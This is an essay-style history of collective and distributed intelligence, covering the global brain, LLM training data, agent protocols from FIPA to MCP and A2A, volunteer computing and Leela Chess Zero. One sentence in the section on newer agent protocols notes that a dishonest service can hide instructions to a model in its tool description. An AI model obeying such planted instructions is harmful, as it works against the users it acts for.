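Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, thought that believers in an intelligent internet were crediting the network with what people had done. In *Digital Maoism* (2006), he argued that the internet is valuable because it connects people, and that treating it as a being with its own opinions devalues them. He gave the example of popurls, a website that automatically combined lists of popular stories from other automated sites. On May 27, 2006, it featured a student's ice cream-eating record and buried news of a serious earthquake in Java. The earthquake appeared there only because professional journalists, several layers of aggregation down, had reported it.

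Lanier accepted that crowds are sometimes clever. When students guess how many jellybeans are in a jar, the average is usually very close to the true number. But he thought individuals were needed to fill the jar and ask the question.

He also made an economic argument in Communications of the ACM. People upload writing, pictures and votes without pay, and they accept this partly because the result seems to come from a machine rather than from them. The money goes to whoever owns the computers. "The aggregator is richer than the aggregated," he had written in 2006, when Google News was in better financial shape than most of the reporters it depended on.

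The law professor Yochai Benkler, in *Extracting Signal From Noisy Spin* (2006), replied to Lanier that people who produce knowledge together online are doing "the polar opposite of Maoism". He saw their work as a new system alongside markets, firms and governments, one that individuals can join alone or with others. Heylighen's account of why people contribute supports him, since reputation and feedback may be enough reward for someone who spends an evening improving an encyclopedia article. But Lanier was mostly worried about people like investigative reporters, who need a salary.

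Lanier also claimed that nobody could ever tell whether the network was intelligent, because people lower their standards to make machines look smart. This is a fair warning about chatbots and popularity rankings, but it applies less when a computer can check the result, as one did with the Claude agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Did large models absorb the global brain?

Supporters of the global brain can argue that it arrived in another form, because web users wrote most of the text from which large language models learned. Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, calls these models "Collective Knowledge", a condensed form of humanity's cultural and technical output whose apparent intelligence emerges in conversation. The models also do much of what Heylighen and Bollen wanted from a thinking web. Anyone can ask a chatbot about a dog that licks mirrors and get an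 answer that draws on many pages, even if those pages use different words from the question.

The composition of the training text supports this defense. Touvron, Lavril, Izacard and colleagues (2023) published the full mixture for LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta:

| Source | Share of training text |
|---|---|
| General web pages | 82% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% |
| Public code on GitHub | 4.5% |
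| Books | 4.5% |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 2% |

Training the largest model in the family took more than two passes through Wikipedia and about one through most of the web pages, so Wikipedia made up a larger share of the training than its size alone would give it.

Web users also helped decide which pages the models learned from. For most of the general web text, Meta's researchers kept only pages that resembled the ones Wikipedia cites. OpenAI drew 22% of GPT-3's training mixture from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. This is close to Bollen and Heylighen's idea that people's choices should strengthen the useful parts of the web.

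So the knowledge in these models has a collective origin, although "the crowd" includes paid journalists and companies as well as volunteers. The crowd's share has probably fallen since then, because developers now also train models on text generated by other models and by having them attempt problems with checkable answers. Most developers no longer publish a list like Meta's.

The defense is much weaker on control. Anyone can correct a Wikipedia article, but only a model's developer can retrain it, choose its sources and decide how much each one counts. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange group, agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. Some users tried to delete or deface their own answers in protest, and the site restored the answers and suspended accounts. Lanier's remark about aggregators fits this case. Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus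 collective intelligence*, also describes language models as statistical models of human language on the web, but he concludes that they capture people's data and preserve existing power. He wants collective intelligence as an alternative to such AI.

Large models also don't learn the way Heylighen described. In the noun experiment, every click changed the network for the next visitor. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Companies use some conversations and ratings to train later models, which is a slower form of learning from users, but each company decides what to keep. Language models learn from records of past interaction, such as answers that programmers debated and voted on, but they can also learn from books whose authors never met.

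Chatbots may even weaken the process that produced those records. Stigmergy depends on public traces, and a programmer who asks a chatbot in private leaves none for the next person. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and post quality, measured by votes, changed little. This suggests that ChatGPT was replacing more than beginners' questions.

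In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Burtch, Lee and Chen also found a decline at Stack Overflow, but none in Reddit's communities for programmers. They suggested that social ties had protected Reddit. People who visit a site partly for each other's company still have that reason to return when a chatbot can answer their questions.

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks a global brain may be forming around the models instead of inside them. In lectures at the University of Lisbon in 2024, she argued that many people are becoming nodes in a network that includes AI services from competing companies, and that these services might organize themselves into larger systems that nobody understands. No single company would control such a network, so it would fit Heylighen's definition better than a language model does. But Schneider was warning about safety,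 and she did not establish that the network would be more capable than its best model.

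## Agent societies: programs that talk, trade and negotiate

In Heylighen's global brain, people did most of the thinking. Other researchers wanted to build a society of programs, each specialized in one kind of work, that would hire and help one another.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known case for a society inside a single mind in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He described thinking as the work of many agents, each too simple to be intelligent itself. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder switches on Begin, Add and End. Add uses Find to locate a block, Get to pick it up and Put to place it. Agents also compete. Builder and Wrecker, which knocks towers down, both work under Play. If their conflict goes on too long, Play loses influence and Eat or Sleep may take over. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety of such agents and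 doubted that any single principle could produce it.

Two years later, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's *Markets and Computation* proposed a society of programs that trade for money. The programs would rent processor time and storage from the owners of machines, sell services to one another, and earn royalties for the people who wrote them. Suppose a program sells route plans for 5 cents each and pays 2 cents for processor time and 1 cent for map data, making 2 cents a plan. If other programs bid the processor time up to 5 cents, it loses money and stops, which frees the processor for work that someone values more. The program can make this decision from the price alone, without information about who wants the processor or why.

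Miller and Drexler argued that no central scheduler could run a large network well, because thousands of programmers each know something different about which jobs matter. They also expected the market as a whole to become intelligent. They wrote that human society was arguably the most intelligent system known, since no individual could match what the computer industry alone had achieved. Payment for each use would give people a reason to put their knowledge into programs. They admitted that accounting and haggling cost too much for small transactions, so they expected small programs to group into "firms" that don't charge for every internal exchange. Their market was meant to allocate work, while others, such as John Holland, used markets as a learning method.

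Software agents became a fashionable subject around 1994, as the web spread. *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999), by Nwana and Ndumu of British Telecom, described the goal as connecting separately developed agents so that the group could do what no single agent could. Such an ability is emergent in the sense used here. The paper's main example was a trip from a town near London to the East Coast of the United States. Airlines, railways and hotels each hold their own data and want to make money from it. If each supplied an agent for its own service, a traveler's agent could negotiate with all of them, and nobody would have to write one program for the whole travel industry.

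Some researchers expected this work to lead well beyond travel. Alonso (2002) argued in *AI and Agents* that research on agents had brought the field closer to its original goal of systems with general competence.

### Booking a flight by contract net

A society of programs needs a way to decide which program does what. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) proposed three steps: a program with a task announces it, programs that could do it bid, and the program that announced the task awards the contract.

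Smith demonstrated this in a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles. Processing stations announced that they needed signals from their area. Each sensor station bid to the nearest processing station, since a short link was less likely to fail. The processing stations then chose bidders that covered the area with a good mix of sensors. The two kinds of station thus chose each other without a central program.

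Agents booking a flight could follow the same steps, but they needed a language for their messages. The two main ones were KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and the language of FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body with 56 members in 17 countries by January 2000. Both languages label every message with the act it performs, such as asking, telling or proposing, an idea from the philosophy of language. Here is a simplified announcement in FIPA's language, for a traveler called Anna:

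```
(cfp
  :sender    annas-agent
  :receiver  (set airline-A airline-B airline-C)
  :protocol  FIPA-Contract-Net
  :ontology  FIPA-PTA
  :reply-by  noon
  :content   (trip-summary
               :destination "Dublin"
               :origin "Frankfurt am Main"
               :budget (upper 350 EUR)))
```

The label "cfp" stands for "call for proposals", and the ontology line names the content's vocabulary, here FIPA's terms for travel.

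Suppose airline A proposes a six-hour journey with one change for 240 euros, B proposes a two-hour direct flight for 290 euros, and C refuses because it has no seats. Anna has told her agent that she values an hour of her time at 20 euros. Counting her time, A's offer costs her 240 + 6 × 20 = 360 euros and B's costs 290 + 2 × 20 = 330 euros, so her agent accepts B's proposal and rejects A's. B's agent then books the seat and sends a confirmation. If the journey included a bus, B's agent could announce that part as a new task and take bids on it.

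This works only if all the agents interpret "budget" and "origin" the same way. Smith's protocol specified what kind of information belonged in each part of a message, but he left the content as "the difficult task of the user".

### Why agents needed a shared ontology

In this field, an ontology is a file that defines a set of terms and the relations among them. In *The Semantic Web* (2001), web inventor Tim Berners-Lee and his colleagues Hendler and Lassila explained the need for one with the example of a business that hires a clown service to deliver balloons to its customers and sends over its list of addresses. Many of them are post office boxes, because the business uses "address" for the place where it sends bills, so the clowns end up entertaining postal workers.

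Their solution was to give every concept its own identifier on the web, so that a billing address and a street address could never share a name by accident. Data would be written as three-part statements, such as "field 5 in database A – is of type – zip code". An ontology would add rules that let a program work out that a Cornell University address, being in Ithaca, is in New York State. The ontology could also record that one company's "zip code" is another's "postal code".

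People had to write all of this down, and the details were harder than they looked. FIPA (2000) reissued a 1997 specification for travel agents that includes a sample booking from Frankfurt to Dublin. The travel broker's agent refuses the first request because Germany has two cities called Frankfurt, so the traveler's agent tries again with "Frankfurt am Main". The specification tells programmers to use the international standard for country codes, but its sample messages place Frankfurt in GE (Georgia) and Dublin first in FR (France) and later in IR (Iran). These may not all be mistakes, because FIPA warned that it had deliberately left in some inconsistencies to imitate messages from different companies. Even so, a program that looked up the codes would have placed Dublin in the wrong country. The ontology also had no adequate way to describe a hotel.

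Nwana and Ndumu suspected that the ontology problem, getting agents to share definitions of terms, was the main obstacle to separately built agents working together. An agent can interpret "first leg" correctly only if it knows that the conversation is about travel, so the definitions depend on the task as well as the subject. Yet they found few papers on the problem. Researchers preferred to work on formal logics of belief and intention, and on coordination and negotiation, where many of the solutions dated from before 1994.

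Translating between ontologies instead of sharing one quickly becomes a lot of work. If 20 companies each have their own, there are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs to connect. A common ontology reduces that to 20 translations, one for each company, but all 20 companies have to accept it.

### Four attempts to build agent societies

The most commercial attempt came from General Magic, which former Apple engineers founded in 1990. Its language, Telescript, let an agent stop partway through its work, move to another machine with its data, and carry on there. AT&T opened a network for these agents in 1994 and closed it in 1996, and General Magic shut down in 2002.

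Researchers liked mobile agents because an agent that travels from London to a server in New York can finish a long negotiation there without sending every message across the Atlantic. Nwana and Ndumu replied that there were hundreds of experimental systems for building such agents but no clear application that needed the agents. A mobile agent still had to understand the service it visited, and the host had to trust a stranger's program.

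DARPA, the US military's research agency, had more success with its program Control of Agent-Based Systems (CoABS). Its software "grid" let existing military programs find and message one another, and a project that began in February 2000 used it to connect the incompatible command systems of allied forces. James Hendler, who ran the agency's work on agents, told his researchers in a September 2001 farewell, *Message from Jim Hendler*, that CoABS was moving into use in all the military services. But nobody has the authority to impose a common vocabulary on the web, as armed forces can on their suppliers.

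Agentcities, an international project of the early 2000s, was closer to an open society. Its members ran a network of FIPA-compatible platforms where anyone's agents could offer services and combine those of others. Travel was again the favorite test. *Experiences in the use of FIPA agent technologies* (2000) describes an earlier EU-sponsored trial in which personal agents, brokers and travel services arranged trips together. On Agentcities, researchers ran a continuous game in which competing travel agents bought flights, hotel rooms and event tickets at auction for their customers. The customers were also programs, so the game tested bidding strategies and messages but not whether real travelers wanted the service.

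The Semantic Web was the most ambitious of the four. Berners-Lee and colleagues began their article with a story about Lucy and Pete, whose mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, finds well-rated clinics within 20 miles that her mother's insurance covers, and matches the clinics' open appointments with the family's calendars. The resulting plan would have Pete driving home in rush hour, so his agent searches again.

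Under the article's plan, the Semantic Web would be as decentralized as possible. Anyone could define a new term, just as anyone could publish a web page, and the system would tolerate contradictions as the web tolerates broken links. Earlier systems for storing knowledge had required everyone to share the same definition of terms such as "parent" or "vehicle", and these systems became unmanageable as they grew. The clinic's office manager, who had never studied computer science, would label its pages using ordinary software.

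DARPA funded a language for writing such ontologies from 2000 to 2006. A successor, OWL, became an official web standard in 2004. Scientists adopted it in fields such as biology and geography, but Lucy and Pete's agents did not appear.

### Where were the agents?

A conference speaker had called agents that act for people on the web a distant prospect. In *Agents and the Semantic Web*, Hendler (2001) thought this too pessimistic because a standard ontology language was on its way. Six years later, in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007) observed that there had been a lot of research and talk but few real-world implementations. The ontology language OWL had been a standard for three years by then, so the lack of a common language could no longer explain the shortage.

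*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, described several obstacles to writing ontologies for the web, beginning with cost. One project had encoded the knowledge in a chemistry textbook for $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding the web's trillion or so pages would have cost $10 quadrillion, more than 150 times the world's annual economic output. Competitors also had reasons not to agree on terms, and the paper quoted the computer scientist Tom Gruber's remark that "Every ontology is a treaty". Small websites lacked the skill to publish data in the required form, and nobody had a good method for dealing with liars.

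Labels also leave much of the meaning unsettled. A web page can mark "Joe's Pizza" correctly as a company name, but hundreds of businesses have that name. "HP" probably means Hewlett-Packard in a list of technology companies and Helmerich & Payne in a list of stock symbols. A program has to work out from context which company is meant, with or without the Semantic Web.

Halevy and colleagues proposed learning meanings from the way people already used words, which didn't require anyone to agree on terms first. Researchers had collected 2.5 million different sets of column headings from tables on the web. If two headings almost never appear in the same table but keep appearing alongside the same other headings, they are probably synonyms, as "Company" and "Company Name" are. Large language models later did something similar with whole texts.

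The web developer Seth Ladd (2007) pointed to a difficulty at the user's end in *I'm Squinting… But No Agents So Far*. He imagined asking an agent to book a dentist's appointment every six months and move it if something very important came up. Another adult would understand this request, perhaps after a question or two, but a program of the time would have needed a definition of "very important". Even a perfect ontology shared with the dentist would not have supplied one.

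### Did agents only lack customers?

McBurney and Luck (2007) disputed that agents had failed, replying to Hendler in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* that agent technologies were everywhere. That may be true of the techniques, but it doesn't show that agents fulfilled the larger hope of an open society in which strangers' programs combine their abilities.

A better defense is that the protocols were sound but businesses had no reason to use them. Nwana and Ndumu noted in 1999 that most companies selling personal and information agents were still losing money, and that it was unclear who would ever profit from agents or how. In a discussion of The Noisy Channel's *Is SOA Enabling Intelligent Agents* (2008), one participant argued that almost nobody had worked out how to charge for access to a database, so owners had little incentive to make their data readable by other people's programs.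 An airline may even prefer its prices to be hard to compare. Halevy and colleagues supported part of this defense. They thought engineers understood the technology the Semantic Web required and the remaining problems were largely social.

Two examples suggest that companies can agree on meanings when they benefit from doing so. Airlines have long used three-letter airport codes, so FRA always means the airport in Frankfurt am Main. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced schema.org, a common vocabulary for labeling web pages. Millions of sites adopted it, partly because labeled pages could get more prominent search results. But a few search companies, rather than a community of equals, provided the vocabulary and rewarded sites for using it.

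But the defense overrates the protocols. Nwana and Ndumu, who took part in FIPA's work, called its language ambiguous and vague and saw no good way to test whether an agent followed it correctly. The problems of incentives and meaning also partly overlapped. Airport codes are cheap to hand-code and useful to every airline, but hand-coding everything a family might ask of a clinic is expensive, and each request earns little. More customers would have funded more ontologies, but probably not enough to cover requests like Ladd's.

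### Language models as interpreters

Agent protocols returned once language models could interpret messages. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies.

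Under MCP, a service sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. A model reads the list and chooses which to use. Under A2A, each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills, and other agents send it tasks. The message format is still fixed, as it was in FIPA's language, but people no longer have to define every term in advance.

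| | FIPA agents, around 2000 | MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a service | A directory lists agents by formal type | Tool lists and agent cards include plain-language descriptions |
| Form of a message | A labeled act, such as "propose", with content in a formal language | Fixed fields that can hold ordinary text |
| Meaning of the content | People write a shared ontology beforehand | A language model interprets it from context |
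| Vague or unexpected request | The agent fails unless a programmer foresaw the case | The model can make a guess or ask a question |

A model asked for a flight from "Frankfurt" to Dublin can infer from the traveler's home address which Frankfurt she means, and can reasonably guess which events are more important than a dentist's appointment. Since the newer protocols are in some ways simpler than FIPA's, this is strong evidence that meaning was a bottleneck. It doesn't show that a society of agents is more capable than its best member, which would require evidence about how well agent teams perform.

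Minsky expected intelligence to come from the variety of simple agents, and the researchers of the 1990s expected it to come from separately built specialists. An agent that uses MCP or A2A usually gets its understanding of language from a large, centrally trained model, often the same one that runs the agent it is talking to. Control over the services that agents use can still be distributed, but their understanding of language comes from models built by a few developers.

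The other hurdles that Halevy and colleagues listed remain. Deception has arguably become easier, because a dishonest service can hide instructions to the model in its description. Competitors can still refuse to cooperate. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon's site for its users.

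## Grid and volunteer computing: borrowed machines as a supercomputer

Miller and Drexler had imagined programs renting processor time from the owners of idle machines. By the late 1990s, other researchers were collecting idle time without software agents bargaining for it. They offered computing power that AI researchers could use like anyone else, and didn't expect intelligence to appear once enough computers were connected.

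### The case for borrowed computers

In *Computational Grids*, Foster and Kesselman (1998) compared computing to electricity around 1910, when each user had to run a generator. They proposed a "computational grid" that would supply computing the way a power grid supplies electricity. They expected users to have 1,000 times as much computing power within five years.

Office computers were busy only about 30% of the time, but Foster and Kesselman thought that using the idle time would just double what these machines delivered. They expected most of the thousandfold gain to come from many users taking turns on very powerful computers. A program that analyzes heart recordings runs only when a patient has one taken, so many clinics could share one such computer. People saving for retirement could also use a distant supercomputer for a few seconds to test their investments.

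Both the hardware of a grid and control over it were distributed. Foster later proposed a definition that required a grid to join computers belonging to different organizations, each with its own rules about who could use them.

Volunteer computing extended the idea to strangers' home computers. On January 26, 2003, SETI@home averaged 54 teraflops, or 54 trillion operations per second. That was more than the 41-teraflop peak of the fastest supercomputer, Japan's Earth Simulator, but less than the combined peak of the top four, which was 73.7 teraflops according to TOP500's *November 2002*, the list current at the time. In *Distributed Computing Economics* (2003), Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, called SETI@home the world's most powerful computer and wrongly wrote that it beat the combined peak of those four.

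Folding@home, which Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford University launched in 2000, simulates how proteins fold. This work was harder to divide because each moment of a simulation depends on the one before, so a thousand computers can't each take a thousandth of it. But when a protein folds is largely a matter of chance. If a protein takes 10,000 nanoseconds to fold on average and a home computer can simulate only 20, one run has about a 1 in 500 chance of catching the protein as it folds, and 10,000 independent runs should catch it about 20 times. The laboratory could work out the folding speed from the number of successes. Later it combined short runs into a map of the shapes a protein passes through and the odds of moving from each to the next.

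When the coronavirus spread in early 2020, Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. By its own count it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Late that year, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shapes of proteins far more accurately than any earlier program, after less than two weeks of training on 128 processor cores in a data center. The trained network needed much less computing than simulation to predict a protein's final shape. It didn't make the volunteers' work redundant, because Folding@home studied the folding itself, which AlphaFold did not simulate.

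The SETI@home team also built BOINC, software that lets any scientist recruit volunteers. Its first public use was in June 2004, with SETI@home itself, according to *Scientists from Different Fields Line Up to Join the BOINC Family* (Alexander, 2004). By the end of 2018, volunteers were lending about 700,000 devices to some 30 projects, most of which used BOINC. Anderson, who led the software's development, put the devices' combined average speed at 93 petaflops in *BOINC* (2019). He calculated that a large project spent about $100,000 a year to get one petaflop, for which Amazon would have charged $42 million. The $100,000 excludes what volunteers paid for their computers and electricity.

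Volunteer computing lost its lead over supercomputers. *HEP@Home*, a 2004 paper on using BOINC for particle physics, had repeated a forecast that public computing would outperform any supercomputer and that the gap would widen. But in November 2018 a single American supercomputer, Summit, ran at 143 petaflops, more than all of Anderson's volunteers combined. Korpela and colleagues report that the number of active computers in SETI@home fell from 350,000 in 2006 to 140,000 in 2020. Faster chips still made the project six times as fast over that period, but the fastest supercomputer became about 500 times as fast.

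Anderson thought volunteers could soon supply thousands of times more computing power, but only about one in 3,000 of the world's personal computers was taking part. SETI@home had recruited its million active participants during a year of worldwide media coverage, and their numbers fell when the coverage declined. Leaderboards and team contests kept some people participating, and a few bought computers with several graphics chips to climb the rankings.

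### What a dollar bought in 2003

Even a free computer is a bad deal if sending it the work costs more than doing the work at home. Gray set out to find which jobs were worth sending. He started from 2003 prices: $2,000 for a computer with a 2-gigahertz processor, $200 for a 200-gigabyte disk, and $100 a month for an internet link of one megabit per second. From these he estimated that one dollar bought any one of the following:

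- 1 gigabyte sent over the internet
- 10 trillion processor instructions, or about 8 hours of processor time
- 1 gigabyte of disk space
- 10 million database lookups
- 10 terabytes of data moved to or from a disk

Gray claimed to be right only to within a factor of three. A dollar's worth of computing was 10 trillion instructions and a dollar's worth of network traffic was a billion bytes, so the two costs balance at

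*10 trillion instructions ÷ 1 billion bytes = 10,000 instructions per byte*

Below this ratio, a job costs more to send than to compute. Gray thought sending a job would become really attractive at 30,000 instructions per byte, though elsewhere in the paper he put the figure at 100,000. Bell, Gray and Szalay (2005) judged in *Petascale Computational Systems* that most scientific tasks were well below 10,000.

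SETI@home sent each computer half a megabyte of data, at a cost of a twentieth of a cent, and got back 12 hours of computing worth $1.50. At Gray's rates, that is about 30 million instructions per byte, 3,000 times what it needed to break even. Gray estimated that the project had spent about a million dollars on network traffic and received more than a billion dollars' worth of processor time. Volunteers had also paid about $100 million for electricity.

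Other jobs were spread over a wide range:

| Job | Instructions per byte sent | Worth sending? |
|---|---|---|
| Loading data into a database | 1,000 | No |
| Finding stars and galaxies in images of the sky | 10,000 | Break-even |
| Rendering images for *Toy Story 2* | 200,000 to 600,000 | Yes |
| Simulating a spreading crack | Over 1 million | On cost alone |
| SETI@home | About 30 million | Yes |

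The Cornell Theory Center's crack simulation took in 100 megabytes, produced 10 gigabytes and needed more than seven years of processor time. At Gray's prices, that is over $7,000 of computing for about $10 of traffic. Yet it could not run on scattered computers, because its processors had to exchange results throughout the job. Such a simulation divides an object into small regions and shares them among processors, and a crack in one region changes the stress in the next. The break-even rule includes only the data that enters and leaves the whole job, but most of this job's traffic was between processors.

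Gray concluded that the simulation should run on a Beowulf cluster, a group of ordinary computers joined by a fast local network. According to the ACM Queue version of his paper, a dollar bought about 10 terabytes of local traffic, 10,000 times as much as over the internet. A cluster used the same cheap processors as a grid but put them in one room. Like the simulation, training a neural network across many machines requires them to keep exchanging results.

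Gray wrote, "If telecom prices drop faster than Moore's law, the analysis fails." Moore's law is the steady growth in chip performance per dollar, and telecom prices had fallen more slowly than that for 40 years. A year earlier, in Physics Today (2002), Foster had predicted the opposite. He wrote that network performance was doubling every 9 months and computing power every 18. At those rates, networks would improve a hundredfold in five years and computers only tenfold, until communication "becomes essentially free".

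Foster's main example was the network between American supercomputer centers, which had gone from 56 kilobits per second in 1985 to 40 gigabits per second. That was the speed of the best research links, but for borrowed home computers the price of ordinary bandwidth, which Gray had measured, matters more. By the early 2020s Amazon's cloud charged about 9 cents to send a gigabyte out over the internet, roughly a tenth of Gray's price, while a dollar's rental of AI chips bought more than 10,000 times as many operations as Gray's dollar had. Large internet companies paid much less for bandwidth than Amazon's customers did, but their prices hadn't fallen ten-thousandfold either.

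### Early attempts to use volunteers for AI

FreeHAL was a chatbot that answered questions from a semantic network, a store of facts such as "a dog is an animal" linked by their relationships. It won a popularity prize in a 2008 chatbot contest. Its volunteer project, FreeHAL@home, used people's computers to generate these facts and convert them into a form the chatbot could use. The developers chose this work because it took a long time and many computers could do it independently. The online chatbot composed its answers on the project's own servers. Adding more volunteer computers could give it more facts of the same kind but could not improve the way it reasoned.

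MindModeling@Home, started in 2007, was for psychologists who write programs that imitate how people remember, decide and react. These programs have settings, such as how quickly memories fade, and researchers look for the values that best reproduce real people's behavior. Six settings with ten values each give a million combinations to run. *MindModeling@Home . . . and Anywhere Else You Have Idle Processors* (Harris, Gluck and colleagues) described these growing computing needs as an obstacle to progress in the field. The runs were independent, so the project could divide them among volunteers' computers.

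Each added setting multiplies the number of runs by ten, so volunteers soon cannot keep up. Moore, of the same group, therefore wrote search methods that concentrate on promising regions instead of trying every combination. The project aimed to explain human thinking, and it produced better-fitting models of particular tasks.

MLC@Home, based at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, did train neural networks. By 2021 it had more than 2,200 volunteers with 7,800 computers (MLC@Home, 2021). Each computer trained a small network on its own and sent it back. One of the resulting collections has over a million networks, 10,000 for each of 100 simple machines that the networks learned to imitate. The networks average about two megabytes each and total 2.25 terabytes. The researchers wanted to see how networks of the same shape store similar learned behavior, and they published the collection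 for others to study. They explicitly ruled out competing with the best AI systems. The project ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

A million small networks can't replace a large one, because none of them learns from what the others have learned. A few researchers tried to train a single network on borrowed machines. *MLitB* describes one such system, which remained a prototype. Web browsers trained the network together and synchronized their changes, so anyone could help by opening a web page.

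### Leela Chess Zero

The greatest success of volunteer computing in AI was the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, a neural network that had learned chess by playing against itself and then beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. DeepMind released neither the program nor the network. A month later Gary Linscott, who had worked on Stockfish, announced Leela as an open project to reproduce AlphaZero's method on volunteers' computers.

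Leela's network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each legal move, and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. To choose a move, the program explores several hundred possible continuations, guided by the network. The search usually judges moves better than the network does at first glance. Its share of attention to each move, π, can therefore serve as a lesson for the network, along with the game's final result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces this error:

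*error = (z − v)² − (the sum of π × log p over all legal moves)*

Suppose the network predicted 0.2 in a game that its side went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Suppose also that the network gave two moves probabilities of 20% and 80%, but the search divided its attention 60% to 40%. The second part of the error is then 1.05, and it would fall to 0.67 if the network came to agree with the search. (A further small term, left out here, discourages very large parameters.)

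The volunteers' computers downloaded the latest network, had it play games against itself, and uploaded the records. Machines run by the project's developers trained the network on recent games, and the server sent out the new version. No game depended on any other, so a volunteer could stop at any time. Even a slow computer still playing with last week's network produced useful games.

Leela's games easily pass Gray's test. One of its networks from 2018, with about 24 million parameters, needs roughly 3 billion operations to evaluate a position. At 800 evaluations per move and 100 moves per game, counting both sides, a game takes 240 trillion operations. The record of the game takes up less than a megabyte, so the computer does more than 200 million operations for each byte it returns. Each computer also has to download the network, but it can use one copy for many games. Training the network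 this way would require far more data transfer, because a single gradient would fill nearly 100 megabytes and training takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

Leela entered the Top Chess Engine Championship in April 2018 and finished last in the lowest division, with 25 losses, 2 draws and 1 win, which came when the opposing program crashed. In May 2019, Leela beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the championship's 100-game final. The two programs ran on different kinds of chips, so the margin depended partly on the organizers' choice of hardware, but Leela was clearly among the best chess players in the world. Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020 and regained the lead.

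DeepMind had divided the work in the same way inside its data centers. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to play games and no more than 64 to train the network. The volunteers took over the larger part of the computing, which was also the part that needed the least communication. But they had advantages that most AI projects lack. DeepMind had already found a method that worked, the network fit on a home graphics card, and the rules of chess determine the winner without human judgment.

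SETI@home split its work at the same point. Volunteers' computers could search each piece of a recording separately, but the researchers then had to discard radio interference and find detections from different times that might share a source. Anderson, Werthimer and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home: Data Analysis and Findings*, did this on a single computer cluster in Hanover, Germany, and narrowed the results to 200 candidates for another look. Work that splits into independent pieces can be done well over the internet, but combining the results, including anything learned, is much easier in one place.

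### Why customers chose the cloud

Many jobs that businesses pay for do split into independent pieces, so grids could still have become a big industry. In the late 1990s companies such as Entropia and United Devices tried to sell time on volunteers' computers. Foster and Kesselman (2022) recount in *The History of the Grid* that customers worried about security, limited bandwidth and whether it would pay. Security was a worry because volunteer machines were, in Anderson's words, "anonymous and untrusted", and a bank could not easily hand its customers' data to strangers. Both companies did better with software that used the idle desktops inside a single firm, but that market mostly disappeared too, perhaps because firms moved their computing off the desktop.

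Other startups built markets where anyone with spare capacity could sell it, much as Miller and Drexler had proposed. They expected many suppliers and prices that moved with demand. Instead a few large companies came to sell most rented computing, usually at fixed prices.

Grids succeeded in science. Physicists joined computers at hundreds of sites to analyze data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Their institutions had a reason to share because they were already partners in the same experiments, and the analyses consisted largely of independent jobs. Attempts to run one tightly connected job on several supercomputers at once rarely went beyond demonstrations, because every center would have had to keep an expensive, overbooked machine free at the same time.

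Grids were also harder to use than Amazon's cloud, which customers could use with just a credit card. *Cloud Computing and Grid Computing 360-Degree Compared* (Foster, Zhao and colleagues, 2009) noted that researchers had to write proposals to get time on TeraGrid, a leading American grid, and that larger requests needed more complex proposals. Their jobs then waited in a queue until enough processors were free.

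Amazon had been building hundreds of similar computing systems for the different parts of its online store. It turned their common functions into services, which it began renting out around 2006. Other online businesses had similar needs, and faster home connections were creating demand for services such as streaming video. Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on data centers, which became cheaper to run per computer as they grew.

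Foster and Kesselman came to think that commercial grids had lacked large suppliers, the equivalent of power plants. In 1998 they had pointed out that big generators produce electricity more cheaply than small ones, and had wondered whether economics might also lead away from a computer on every desk. They had promised that the largest gain would come from users taking turns on powerful machines. That gain did arrive, but a few companies owned the machines. Amazon began renting out graphics chips in 2010, two years before AlexNet, which was trained on two such chips, won the ImageNet contest.

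## The case for centralized scaling

Data centers full of rented chips mattered to AI largely because researchers had good ways to use them. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

His first example was chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, some entrants to a DARPA competition in the 1970s gave their programs knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Those programs lost to statistical ones that did much more computation.

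Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because they planned each project as if computing power were fixed. Hand-coded knowledge helps right away and is satisfying to add, but progress then levels off, while computation gets exponentially cheaper. Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation.

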